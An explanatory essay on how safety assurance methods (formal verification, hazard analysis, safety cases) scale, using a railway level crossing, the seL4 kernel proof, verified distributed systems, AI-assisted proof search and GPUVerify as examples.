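# How safety assurance methods scale from small examples to large systems

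## What assurance methods are and what it means for them to scale

Safety assurance means producing justified confidence that a system has a required property, such as not killing its users. Its methods fall into three broad families. Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a system meets a written specification. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for hazards (system states that lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough) and the ways a system could reach them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

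Authors usually introduce all of these methods on examples that fit on a page or two. The systems that most need assurance, such as aircraft, operating systems, cloud services and the largest AI models, are big, change often and contain parts that nobody fully understands. A method scales to the extent that it gives the same kind of confidence in these systems as in the small examples, at a price someone is willing to pay.

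### One level crossing, three methods

Level crossings, where a road crosses a railway, account for more than 400 accidents a year in the European Union, according to *Towards the Coordination and Verification of Heterogeneous Systems with Data and Time* (2025). Trains need so much distance to brake that they generally do not stop for crossings, so safety depends on road users being off the track. At a crossing with a barrier, a sensor before the crossing detects the train, a controller lowers the barrier, and a sensor beyond it signals when the train has gone.

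Formal verification starts from a specification, the precise statement of what the system must do. *The Railroad Crossing Problem* puts the safety requirement in one line: if a train is in the crossing, the gate is closed. *A Simplification of a Real-Time Verification Problem* (2010) writes the same thing in temporal logic, a notation for statements about behaviour over time. With plainer names for the states, it reads:

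□ (train = crossing ⇒ gate = down)

The box means "at every moment of every possible run". The engineer then describes the system as a small abstract machine. The train is away, approaching or crossing; the gate is up, lowering, down or raising; and the controller follows a set of rules. A model checker, a program that explores every state the machine can reach, either confirms that the formula holds or prints a sequence of events that breaks it.

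Suppose the controller's rule is to raise the gate whenever a train leaves. This works on a single track, but with two tracks the checker will find a run in which train A enters, train B approaches while the gate is already down, A leaves, the gate goes up, and B arrives. A human reviewer could easily miss this run, but an exhaustive search will find it if the model contains it. One repair is to count the trains that are near or in the crossing and raise the gate only after the last one leaves. *Timed Automata Benchmark Description* (2020) includes such a counter in its version of the problem.

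Formal verification checks whether a design meets its specification in every case the model allows, so the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. *The Railroad Crossing Problem* points out that no controller can keep the crossing safe if a train can arrive before the gate can close. If the sensor is one kilometre from the crossing and the gate takes 15 seconds to close, a train travelling at 160 km/h arrives in about 22 seconds, and the crossing can be proved safe. At 250 km/h, the train arrives in just over 14 seconds, before the gate has closed. Raising the line speed from 160 to 250 km/h would therefore make the crossing dangerous, even though the theorem would still be true under its original assumption about train speed.

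Hazard analysis identifies ways the system could hurt someone, including ways that no specification covers yet. For the crossing, the hazard is a road user on the track when a train can no longer stop in time. Analysts examine how each part and command could contribute to it. Ice could jam the barrier, the command to lower it could come late, the barrier could close with a lorry still on the rails, or drivers who have waited ten minutes could steer round it. In the last two cases, people could die even though the formula above holds. Some techniques start with the failure of single components, while STPA starts with the commands that controllers issue. Each produces a list of hazards and causes, from which engineers derive new requirements. For the crossing, these might include an obstacle detector and a limit on how long the barrier stays down.

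A safety case helps someone make a decision, such as a regulator deciding whether to approve the crossing. It sets out why anyone should believe that the crossing is safe and what that belief depends on. Its top claim might be that the crossing is acceptably safe for road traffic and for trains up to 160 km/h. Smaller claims support this one: the analysts found the relevant hazards, each hazard has a control, the controller logic is right, and the sensors detect trains. These claims rest on evidence such as the model checker's output, trial records for the sensors and the maintenance schedule. A good case would let the regulator see at once which evidence no longer applies when the line speed goes up.

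The methods depend on each other. Hazard analysis identifies the properties worth proving, and the safety case uses both proofs and hazard lists as evidence. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) calls high assurance in a safety case impossible without a systematic method of finding hazards. That seems right, since an argument that every listed hazard has a control gives little assurance if the list is incomplete.

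### What grows with the system

Donaldson (2026) attributes the limited practical impact of formal methods almost entirely to scale, which he splits into four problems: proofs, algorithms, tools and teams. He is a computer scientist at Imperial College London who worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years before turning to software testing.

Proofs tend to be much longer than the programs they are about. In a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq, a person writes a proof step by step and the machine checks it. The proof can be as intricate as necessary, but somebody has to supply all of it. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, has about 42,000 lines, of which about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the languages it handles and 32,000 are proof. The seL4 operating system kernel has 165,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Donaldson also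 cites an empirical study suggesting that a proof grows with the square of the statement it proves, so that a specification twice as long would need a proof four times as long. Proofs also have to be kept up to date as the program changes, and Donaldson treats this work as part of the same problem. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis objected in 1979 that nobody had reason to think a modified program would be easier to verify than the original.

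Automatic methods spare people the proof-writing and run into arithmetic instead. A system of *n* components, each with *k* possible states, has up to *kⁿ* combined states. This is state explosion, and the crossing shows how quickly it bites. Give each train three states (away, approaching, crossing), leave out the gate and the controller, and let a checker examine a million combinations a second:

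| Trains | Combinations (3ⁿ) | Time to examine them all | Combinations if trains are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 729 | under a millisecond | 28 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.06 seconds | 66 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes | 231 |
| 30 | 206 trillion | 6.5 years | 496 |
| 40 | 12 quintillion | 385,000 years | 861 |

Tracking time increases the number of combinations further. If each train also has a clock that counts from 0 to 20, its three states become as many as 63, and just six trains can have over 60 billion combinations. Real tools represent clocks more efficiently than this, but they still reach a limit. In a related problem, a controller must let trains through a critical point one at a time. *Horn Clauses for Communicating Timed Systems* (2014) reports that earlier researchers used the model checker Uppaal to prove safety for up to six trains, then gives a different method that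 covers any number.

The last column of the table shows why researchers put so much effort into shortcuts. If the trains are interchangeable, the checker need only record how many are in each state, which reduces billions of combinations to hundreds. If each track has its own speed limit, most of that reduction is lost. Donaldson describes similar limits for other shortcuts. Removing detail makes the model smaller but produces false alarms, and skipping equivalent orders of events usually still leaves an exponential number to check. Another approach is to use an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar objects can be satisfied. Its drawback is proof brittleness, which means that a working proof may fail or time out after someone renames a variable or reorders two assertions.

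The remaining two problems are less mathematical. Researchers often define and test a method on a toy language, whereas real code has macros, templates, inline assembly and a build system that someone has to reproduce before analysis can start. This gap can remain wide even in a field with long experience of formal methods, such as railways, which have used them for over thirty years. In *Formal Methods in Railways*, Ferrari and ter Beek (2021) examined 328 studies and found that nearly half used model checking, while only 6% generated code from their models and 1% applied static analysis, which looks for errors in a program without running it. Most of the work concerned abstract models, so a proof about the crossing's gate logic would usually not cover the program in the trackside cabinet.

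Hall called it a myth that formal methods require highly trained mathematicians, arguing that the work is mostly writing specifications and that the mathematics for this is easy. Donaldson disagrees. In his experience, specifications are harder than Hall suggests, and many of the methods also need proofs. Work is also hard to divide among a team when a small change to the code can force a large change in someone else's proof.

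AI has already changed some of this. Donaldson holds that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in writing formal proofs, and nobody has to trust them because a proof checker rejects wrong proofs. He expects them to make it easier to build tools, repair proofs and learn proof assistants. He is less hopeful about algorithms, because a capable language model does not make a state space smaller. A proof checker also cannot catch a mistake in the specification, so the crossing with the lorry on the rails would still pass.

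That leaves hazard analysis and safety cases, for which two other quantities matter more. One is the number of interactions. An analyst who considers 100 components one at a time has 100 cases to examine, but those components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Many accidents happen without any component failing. If a traffic light beyond the crossing turns red and the queue backs up over the rails, the light, the barrier and the controller have all worked as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* gives this reason for calling it impractical to understand failures in complex systems by splitting them into components. In practice, analysts examine only the interactions that look important, and the larger the system, the more the result depends on how well they choose.

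The other quantity is the number of people who must understand the document. One engineer can hold the whole argument for the level crossing in her head. For a large system, the author of one branch may never have met the author of the next, and the person who signs it off may have read neither branch closely. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020), a review of research on security arguments of the same form, notes that authors can seldom present a complete case even for a small illustration, because a complete case requires too much information. Changes in staff and in the system add to the difficulty. When Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018), in *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*, surveyed 124 people who work on safety-critical systems, their answers suggested that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and project memory, neither of which survives staff turnover well. They also cite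 interviews with 14 practitioners who had to work out the safety effects of changes, and who felt overwhelmed by the information and had trouble trusting and updating earlier analyses.

### How the field has tested its methods

Despite these problems, there is no large literature on which methods hold up in practice. *The state of practice in system safety research evaluation* (Rae, Nicholson and Alexander, 2010) classified two years of papers at the IET System Safety conference by the knowledge they offered and how it had been evaluated. A small group of observational papers had strong evaluation. A much larger group offered unevaluated guidance on how to do safety work, and most of these papers did not give enough information for someone else to evaluate it later.

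Newer surveys of particular methods report similar results. Of the 328 railway studies, Ferrari and ter Beek classed 41% as examples, which validate a method by applying it to an illustration. Another 38% were experience reports, which describe use on real systems, and 13% fell between the two. Five studies, or 1.5%, were case studies in the strict sense of a planned inquiry into real work with several sources of evidence. Only 18 documented the development of a real railway product.

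Another weakness of security arguments is that few proposals for them have been validated independently. Of the 51 papers in *Security Assurance Cases*, 36 validated their proposals in some way, 21 of them on an illustrative case and 11 through what the review counts as case studies. In 31 of the 36, the authors did the validation themselves. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan, Aboelssaad and Alexander, 2020) describes twenty years of academic discussion of safety cases with a "near-total absence of evaluation", although regulators in most safety-critical industries rely on such documents. The manifesto is openly advocacy, but the counts by other researchers are consistent with its claim.

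Hazard analysis is hard to test because checking whether a method finds all the causes of a hazard would require comparing its output with everything that went wrong over the system's whole life. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that such studies are difficult to carry out, so researchers compare methods with each other instead. These comparisons can show that one method yields more scenarios than another, but not how many scenarios both missed or whether the additional ones mattered. The thesis *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries* used interviews and literature surveys and found that researchers do not commonly validate their analyses, and that practitioners who want to do so lack clear guidance.

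Small examples are a poor substitute for real projects, and size is only one reason. Rae and colleagues list other differences: who applies the method, whether they invented it, whether they chose the example to suit it, how much time they have and how complete their information is. In the level crossing example, all of these favour the method. Alexander (2023), in *Exemplar Papers for Reality-Based Safety Engineering*, separates three grades of evidence. Illustration means applying a method to a small example, validation usually means applying it to something realistic in a research setting, and evaluation means finding out how well it works in real practice. He counts a study of a testing technique on real nuclear-industry software as validation only, because university researchers carried it out without the pressures of a live project.

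Most of the evidence about how these methods work on large systems comes from experience reports, usually written by the people who did the work and without a control group. If a team reports that it proved a property of a real program, and the proof is available to check, the report is good evidence that such a proof is possible. Reports are also good evidence of the defects a method found, at least where the developers confirmed and fixed them. The most valuable part is often the account of costs, delays and workarounds, which toy examples can't provide.

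Such a report cannot establish what the team would have found without the method. If a team finds forty problems with a new hazard analysis, the same engineers might have found thirty-five of them in the same number of weeks using only a whiteboard. Problems that the method missed also go uncounted unless a later failure or a rival method reveals them. And the first teams to try a new method are likely to be unusually skilled or unusually keen on it.

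Published reports may well overrepresent successes. Suppose twenty companies try a method and it works for ten. If eight of the successes and one of the failures lead to papers, the literature will show eight successes out of nine. A literature review in the thesis *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) found no study that argued against security assurance cases or reported a failed validation. The thesis lists this as a threat to its own conclusions, since positive results are more likely to be published. Reported problems therefore deserve more weight than reported successes, because a team that is proud of its method has every reason to leave out that the proofs kept breaking or that the analysis came too late to change the design.

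Accident inquiries have the opposite bias, because they exist only when something has failed. Outsiders write them, often with access to documents that a company would never publish, so they can show how a method went wrong when ordinary, busy people used it. Rae and colleagues caution that researchers who work from these inquiries see the events through records that the investigators have already filtered and interpreted.

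## Proving an operating system kernel correct: seL4

An operating system kernel runs with full control of the hardware, so one bug in it can damage everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps only the mechanisms that need this control, such as threads, memory protection and message passing, and leaves the rest, including device drivers, to ordinary programs. A team at the Australian research institute NICTA completed the first correctness proof of its C code in 2009, using the proof assistant Isabelle. At 8,700 lines of C, the kernel is much smaller than Linux but much larger than the controller of a level crossing. The team kept good records of the work the proof required.

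### From specification to C code

The main theorem is that the C code never does anything its specification forbids. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain how the team proved this using three descriptions of the same kernel. The descriptions differ, for example, in how they treat the scheduler, which decides which thread runs next.

The abstract specification describes what the kernel does but not how it does it. Its scheduler is a few lines long. It can switch to any thread that is ready to run or to the idle thread, a placeholder that does no work, and it has no rule for choosing among them.

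The executable specification defines how the scheduler chooses a thread. The scheduler keeps a queue of threads for each priority, searches from the highest priority down and runs the first ready thread it finds, or the idle thread if none is ready. The team derived this specification from a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close enough to mathematics for Isabelle to import. Kernel developers could therefore run the same design that the proof engineers were reasoning about.

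Programmers translated the prototype into C by hand to make the kernel fast. The C code does the same job with pointers, arrays and tightly packed bits.

A lower level refines the one above it if everything the lower level can do is something the upper level permits. To prove this, the engineers define a relation R that links each concrete state *c* to the abstract states *a* it can stand for. They then show, for every operation:

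if R(*a*, *c*) and *c* → *c′*, then there is some *a′* with *a* → *a′* and R(*a′*, *c′*)

Suppose a toy kernel has three threads. A and C are ready, and B is waiting for a message. The abstract state is the set of ready threads, {A, C}. The concrete state marks each thread as ready or waiting and keeps a queue of ready threads, C then A, so that the scheduler doesn't have to search for one. Let R mean that both states have the same ready threads. The concrete scheduler runs C, the first thread in the queue. The abstract scheduler may pick either A or C, so it can match this step by picking C. R still holds afterwards, so the same argument applies to the next step, and therefore to runs of any length.

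The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. Because user programs may do anything in all of these models, the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

A refinement proof guarantees only what the higher-level specification requires. A kernel that always chose the idle thread would satisfy the abstract scheduler specification. The rule that high-priority threads run first appears only in the executable specification, which is one reason this middle level matters when assessing what the theorem guarantees.

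### Why invariants took most of the work

The matching step in the toy kernel depended on a fact that R leaves out, namely that every thread in the queue is ready. If B were at the front, the concrete scheduler would run it, and no abstract step would match. A fact like this, which must hold in every state the kernel can reach between operations, is an invariant. (The real scheduler rechecks each thread before running it, so seL4's own queue invariants are different, for example that the links of each list point to the right neighbours.)

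To prove an invariant, engineers show that it holds at the start and that no operation breaks it. In the toy kernel, the operations that make a thread wait or delete it must both remove it from the queue. Even an operation unrelated to scheduling needs a proof that it never overwrites the queue's memory. A kernel with 20 operations and 80 invariants therefore needs up to 1,600 such proofs, and each further invariant adds up to 20 more. Many are trivial, but engineers still have to identify the ones that aren't.

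seL4 needed about 75 invariants at the abstract level and about 80 at the executable level. One of them is that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. Another concerns capabilities, the tokens that give a program access to an object: if a live object exists anywhere, a capability for it exists in the right place in the kernel's records. The code exploits this. When the kernel wants to reuse a block of memory, it can replace a search of the whole system for leftover references with one quick comparison of pointers.

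According to Klein and colleagues, the first refinement took 8 person-years, of which 80% went into invariants and the rest into matching the two levels. The second took 3 person-years and needed no new invariants. Invariants therefore took up about 6.4 of the 11 person-years of kernel-specific proof, or nearly 60%.

The team also designed the kernel to reduce this work. It runs on one processor, with interrupts switched off during most kernel operations, so two pieces of kernel code never run at once. The programmers avoided several ordinary features of C, including calls through function pointers and taking the address of a local variable. seL4 is good evidence that a team can prove a useful kernel correct if they write it with the proof in mind, but much weaker evidence that they could do the same for an existing kernel written without that discipline.

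### The price, in lines, years and dollars

Published figures for the size of the proof differ because they count different things. *Proof Statistics*, a summary by the research group Trustworthy Systems, gives 200,000 lines of Isabelle for the 2009 proof, including libraries and frameworks. Donaldson's figure of 165,000 lines covers only the two refinement proofs. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, including 1,200 lines of boot code that the proof leaves out. The 200,000-line total therefore amounts to 23 lines of proof per line of kernel, or 27 per verified line. Counting only the refinement proofs, there are 22 lines of proof per verified line.

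The effort needs similar sorting:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 |
| Proof tools, libraries and language frameworks | 9 |
| Specification, prototype and C code, including testing | 2.5 |
| Total of these | 22.5 |
| Usual figure for the whole project | about 25 |

The 25 person-years in Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* include exploratory work and models that the team later abandoned, which probably explains the gap. He puts the kernel proof itself at about 12 person-years, and rounding could account for the difference from 11.

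A standard tool estimates that a kernel of this size would take 4 person-years to build without proof, so the project took between five and six times as much effort as ordinary development. The team expected a second kernel to take only 8 person-years in total, since the tools and libraries would already exist. That forecast assumed the same team doing a similar job, and much of the reduction would depend on keeping people who had already learned how to do the work.

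Klein also puts the cost of the verification at about $700 per line of code, counting the full 25 person-years, or under $350 counting only the 12. He compares this with a quoted $1,000 per line for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security. That level requires less formal proof. He admits the comparison is not entirely fair, because certification covers more than verification and is mostly about security properties.

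The team found 160 bugs in the C code. Testing and early use found 16 of them before the C proof began in earnest, and the proof exposed the other 144. Most were typos, misread specifications or changes that a programmer had made in one place and forgotten to make in another, though many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The first refinement had already led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of which fixed faults in algorithms or design. Nobody ran a determined testing campaign alongside the proof, so the figures do not show how many of the 144 bugs one would have caught for a fraction of the money.

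### How proofs grow

If effort grew in proportion to code size, verifying a million lines at seL4's rate would take about 1,400 person-years. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later analysed the seL4 proofs in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, partly to find out whether the growth is really proportional.

They found three relationships. Code length was proportional to specification length, and proof effort was proportional to proof length. The number of lines needed to prove a lemma (an intermediate theorem) grew quadratically with the size of its statement, measured by the number of distinct definitions it depends on. This is the quadratic growth that Donaldson mentions.

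In this result, proof size grows with the square of the size of the individual statement, not necessarily the size of the code. A program twice as long but made of separate parts of the same kind might need twice as many lemmas of the same size, which would only double the total proof. Statements get bigger when each part of a system depends on many others, and seL4 is a bad case of this. Klein notes that microkernels lack the modularity and strong internal boundaries that help verification scale, and he expected application code to be easier to verify.

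The fit also depends on excluding definitions that appear in a statement but never in its proof, as Klein and colleagues did. Without this step, the correlation was usually much weaker. In a wider study of about 200 developments in Isabelle's public archive, the correlation held well for only about 50, with software proofs prominent among them. Together, the three relationships suggest that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, but the team measured a different part of the project for each one and had no forecasting model. The safest conclusion is that heavily interconnected software takes more effort per line to prove as it grows.

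### Changing a kernel that already has a proof

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis's objection about modified programs was part of a broader 1979 argument that verification could never work for real systems. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people read its proof, discuss it and reuse it, whereas nobody would willingly read thousands of lines of tedious program proof. They also argued that verifying a large system would take more than adding together many small verifications. They expected re-verifying a modified program to take as much work as verifying it the first time, because even a tiny edit to a real program can break everything.

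seL4 offers an unusually direct test of the last point, because Klein and colleagues recorded the cost of several kinds of change:

| Change | Extent | Cost of re-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | Small, no visible effect on behaviour | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A call that batches existing system calls | One day to design and build | Under one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Modified 12% of the Haskell code and added 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the time already invested |
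| Reply capabilities, for faster messages between programs | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort |

In every case, updating the proof took much less effort than the original proof, so the 1979 argument was too pessimistic on this point. It was right, however, that the size of an edit is a poor guide to its consequences. Reply capabilities involved far less code than interrupts and address spaces, yet re-verifying them took more than half as much effort, because they broke assumptions about capabilities on which proofs throughout the kernel relied. Donaldson cites the person-year spent on reply capabilities as an example of the problem the three critics had foreseen. The invariants also support the critics' doubt that a large verification can be the sum of small ones, since each invariant must hold in parts of the kernel that its author never touched.

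The objection about readers has held up less well. The proof was 200,000 lines long, too large for anyone on the team to keep in their head, and Klein considers it far too big and technical to check by hand. Trust in the proof comes from Isabelle's small proof-checking core, and a sceptic could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines. However, people still have to read the specification.

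Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who answered the 1979 paper that year in a *Letter to the Editor*, says it made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. In his view, it contrasted sensible engineering that ignored verification with an unrealistic kind of verification that only the most naive enthusiasts defended. seL4 largely supports him. It shows that a useful system can be proved correct, but there is still a strong practical argument against attempting a proof for software whose basic design changes every month.

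The team has maintained the proof since 2009. In a mailing-list reply, Gerwin Klein (2015) called this work significant but sustainable, and noted that one common reason for changing a kernel, fixing bugs in the code, no longer applied to the verified part. He also described predicting the cost of a new proof as "a bit of a black art". The team tried to choose changes that suited the existing design, left some experimental features unverified, and expected anyone who wanted an unplanned verified feature to pay for it. The maintenance costs therefore reflect a kernel whose developers let the proof influence what they built, and a company with customers waiting for features might have less freedom to do that.

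The proof had grown to around 500,000 lines by 2015 and, according to *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022), to more than a million by 2022. Besides upkeep, that total includes proofs of further properties, such as confidentiality, and of versions for three processor architectures, with work on a fourth under way. The proof has grown fivefold, while the kernel still had only about 10,000 lines of C in 2017.

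### What the theorem takes for granted

Every proof has a trusted base, the things it assumes to be correct. In 2009, the trusted base for seL4's proof included the C compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the boot code and the hardware. The team's argument that the kernel manages its own virtual memory consistently was also only partly formal. Klein and colleagues say the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", so that reviewers can concentrate on the specification and the assumptions.

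Later work removed the compiler from the list. An automatic check now compares the compiled machine code with Isabelle's model of the C code. If the compiler introduces an error, the comparison fails, and the engineers can correct the problem or work around it. But the proof now depends on more verification tools, including two SMT solvers. The team also proved security properties of the abstract specification, for example, that no program can change data without permission. These properties are much easier to prove for the specification than for the code, and because the code refines the specification, they hold for the code too.

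As of 2017, the model still left out caches, the boot process and the passage of time. A proof that leaves out time cannot rule out timing leaks, in which one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take. Sison (2026) reports that the team is still working on a proof that seL4 prevents such leaks, and that this proof will hold only on hardware with certain mechanisms for preventing them.

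No published audit in this literature shows how often assumptions of this kind fail in seL4, but there is a good one for other verified software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They read the code and specifications, ran tests with lost and duplicated network packets and failing disks, and found 16 bugs:

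| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the proved program and the operating system | 11 | A server erased its old disk snapshot before it had safely written the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specification or test case | 2 | An assertion repeated the condition just before it, so it could never fail |

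More than eight months of searching found no bugs in the verified systems' implementation of distributed protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. Protocol bugs were common in unverified systems of the same kind, so proof seems to have worked very well where it applied.

One bug counted under the shim layer crashed code that Verdi's developers had proved correct. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another would build the list of missing entries with a function that called itself once per entry, and would run out of memory for the nested calls. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not model its memory use. In IronFleet, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that discards duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this gap and that their definition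 of correctness did not include the missing guarantee, though users could easily have assumed that it did.

The bugs clustered in a few hundred lines at the edges of the proofs, which is encouraging for anyone with a limited testing budget. The researchers built tests for those edges that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Three systems are a small sample, though, and the researchers searched mainly source code and specifications, so they could have missed faults deeper in the compilers or operating systems.

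### Proving a small part of a large system

Klein, of the seL4 team, called proving millions of lines of code correct infeasible at the time and suggested relying on the kernel to contain unproved code instead. His example is a device that connects a terminal to one of two secret networks without letting information pass between the networks. It runs copies of Linux with around a million lines each, but the design prevents any copy from accessing both networks. Security depends only on the kernel, the start-up software and a component of about 2,000 lines that switches between the networks. When Klein described the device, parts of its security proof were still missing.

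Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, has since flown with seL4 on its mission computer. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, professional attackers received full control of a Linux system inside that computer and tried to break out. They failed, although the same team had successfully attacked earlier versions of the programme's vehicles. Klein and colleagues caution that this does not prove security. It does make the approach credible for systems whose dangerous functions can be separated from the rest, but the architecture must provide that separation because a proof cannot add it afterwards.

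### Language models on seL4's lemmas

seL4's proofs are public, long and difficult, so researchers have begun to use them to test AI. They usually hide the human-written proof of a lemma and have a program attempt a new one, which Isabelle then checks.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoReal, a method in which a model writes the complete proof of a theorem in one go. The model has 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and was trained on about 200,000 seL4 proof steps with explanations. It proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.7%) within 256 attempts each, and 37% within five. An earlier system based on GPT-4 proved 27% of a different selection of seL4 theorems. On the theorems about refinement to C code, AutoReal proved only 13 of 46.

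For each theorem, the researchers gave the model the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used. The 341 proofs it found were short, with 670 steps in total, or about two each. In a separate test on 105 theorems about invariants, the trained model proved 57 when given those definitions and lemmas and 24 without them.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for proofs one step at a time. A small model proposes many possible next steps, Isabelle tries them, and other tools repair rejected steps and discard proof states that have a counterexample. The program continues from the most promising proof states. If it gets stuck, it calls Sledgehammer, Isabelle's link to conventional automatic provers. The combination proved 77.6% of the theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone.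 It found most of its proofs within ten minutes, though a few very slow ones raised the average to more than two hours.

That success rate gives a lemma with a one-line proof the same weight as one with a fifty-line proof. Measured by the length of the human proofs, the system covered 36.2% of the lines, and its success rate fell to around 20% for proofs longer than ten lines. He and his colleagues also estimate that the system would save 71% of expert effort, but no experts took part. They gave it opening lines from existing proofs, which an engineer proving a new theorem wouldn't have, and measured how many it needed to finish the rest.

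Ahn, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *PROMISE*, tried to find more useful precedents by searching for earlier proofs whose goals changed in a similar way from step to step, even if the wording was different. With the same number of queries, their system beat earlier methods by up to 26 percentage points. It uses existing models without further training, so a project could adopt it without first collecting many proofs of its own.

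All three groups mainly used small or older models, so their success rates probably understate what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. But the test leaves out much of the original work, whatever the success rate. The seL4 team had to write the specifications, discover the invariants and break the main theorem into thousands of true and useful lemmas, while the models were given those lemmas. The models also worked on a finished version of the proof, whereas the laborious part of adding reply capabilities was finding out which old statements no longer held and what should replace them.

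Donaldson and his collaborators have started a project, Keystone, that should test more of this work. They plan to use AI and proof assistants to build new verified software, particularly the infrastructure that runs large language models. Nobody has yet written the lemmas for that infrastructure.

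## Automatic checking of GPU programs and railway crossing controllers

The seL4 team had to discover its invariants by hand, and that took up most of the proof effort. Other methods try to do without nearly all of this human work, usually by proving much less about simpler programs. One is GPUVerify, which Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft Research began in 2011. It checks programs for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that run thousands of threads at once, and mainly looks for one kind of mistake, the data race. (Programmers call these programs kernels, but they have nothing to do with operating system kernels.)

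### From thousands of threads to two

A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and no barrier separates the two accesses. A barrier is an instruction where each thread in a group waits for all the others. Races are hard to find by testing. *The GPUVerify Method* (Donaldson, 2014) explains that one model of GPU may resolve a race in the same harmless way every time, so the program passes its tests and then crashes when a customer runs it on different hardware.

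In a simplified version of his example, every thread runs the same line, in which *tid* stands for the thread's own number:

`A[tid] = A[tid] + A[tid + 1]`

Suppose the array starts with 5, 7, 2. Thread 0 should compute 5 + 7 = 12. But if thread 1 finishes first, it will already have changed the 7 to a 9, and thread 0 will compute 14.

GPUVerify checks only one order of events, because checking every possible order is impractical. Ten threads with three instructions each can interleave in about 4 × 10²⁴ ways. Between two barriers, a thread can influence another only by writing to a location that the other also accesses, which is a race. So until the first race, each thread accesses the same locations whatever the order. If one order leads to a race, every order does, so the tool can choose a convenient one, record which locations the threads access and look for conflicts. This argument holds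 only if threads coordinate solely through barriers, as they did in nearly all GPU programs when the project began.

The result is an ordinary sequential program, but it does the work of thousands of threads and is far too long to verify. GPUVerify solves this problem with the two-thread abstraction. Since a race always involves exactly two threads, the tool models only two, whose numbers *s* and *t* can be any two different values within range. A proof for *s* and *t* therefore covers every pair, or 523,776 pairs for 1,024 threads. To allow for whatever the other threads might do, the tool lets every read from shared memory return an arbitrary value.

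In the example, thread *s* reads locations *s* and *s* + 1, and thread *t* writes to location *t*. They conflict if *t* = *s* + 1, as with threads 0 and 1, so GPUVerify reports a race. The programmer can remove it by splitting the line in two:

`temp = A[tid + 1]`
`barrier()`
`A[tid] = A[tid] + temp`

Before the barrier, both threads only read, so they cannot race. After it, thread *s* uses only location *s* and thread *t* only location *t*, and these are different. This proves the program free of races for any number of threads.

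### Guessing loop invariants

Loops are harder, because the tool needs a loop invariant, a fact that is true at the start of every pass through the loop. The proof works as it did for seL4's invariants, with a pass of the loop in place of a kernel operation. For GPU programs, loop invariants often relate a thread's number to the locations the thread has written, and Donaldson did not think it reasonable to ask programmers to supply them. GPUVerify therefore generates many candidates and uses an algorithm called Houdini to discard the bad ones.

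Betts, Chong and colleagues (2016), in *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation*, illustrate loop invariants with two variables, *i* and *j*, that both start at 0. While *i* is below 100, each pass adds 1 to *i* and 2 to *j*. The aim is to prove that *j* ends at 200. Suppose the tool makes four guesses, two of them wrong:

| Guess | First check | Second check | Third check |
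|---|---|---|---|
| *j* = 2*i* | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| *j* ≤ 200 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| *j* = *i* | Discarded | | |
| *j* ≤ 100 | Kept | Discarded | |

All four guesses hold at the start. At each check, Houdini assumes all the remaining guesses and tests whether one more pass through the loop preserves them. At the first check, *j* = 2*i* and *j* = *i* can both be true only if both variables are 0. One pass makes *i* 1 and *j* 2, so *j* = *i* fails. The guess *j* ≤ 100 survives only because the check assumed *j* = *i*. Without that assumption, the second check includes the case *i* = 50 and *j* = 100, where the next pass takes *j* to 102, so *j* ≤ 100 fails too. The two remaining guesses survive the third check. When the loop ends, *i* is at least 100, so *j* = 2*i* is at least 200, and since *j* ≤ 200, *j* must be 200.

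A wrong guess cannot cause a wrong proof, but Houdini can discard a correct guess. Without the guess *j* = 2*i*, Houdini could not have ruled out a state with *i* = 5 and *j* = 200, and would have discarded *j* ≤ 200. The tool therefore needs to guess a set of facts that support each other.

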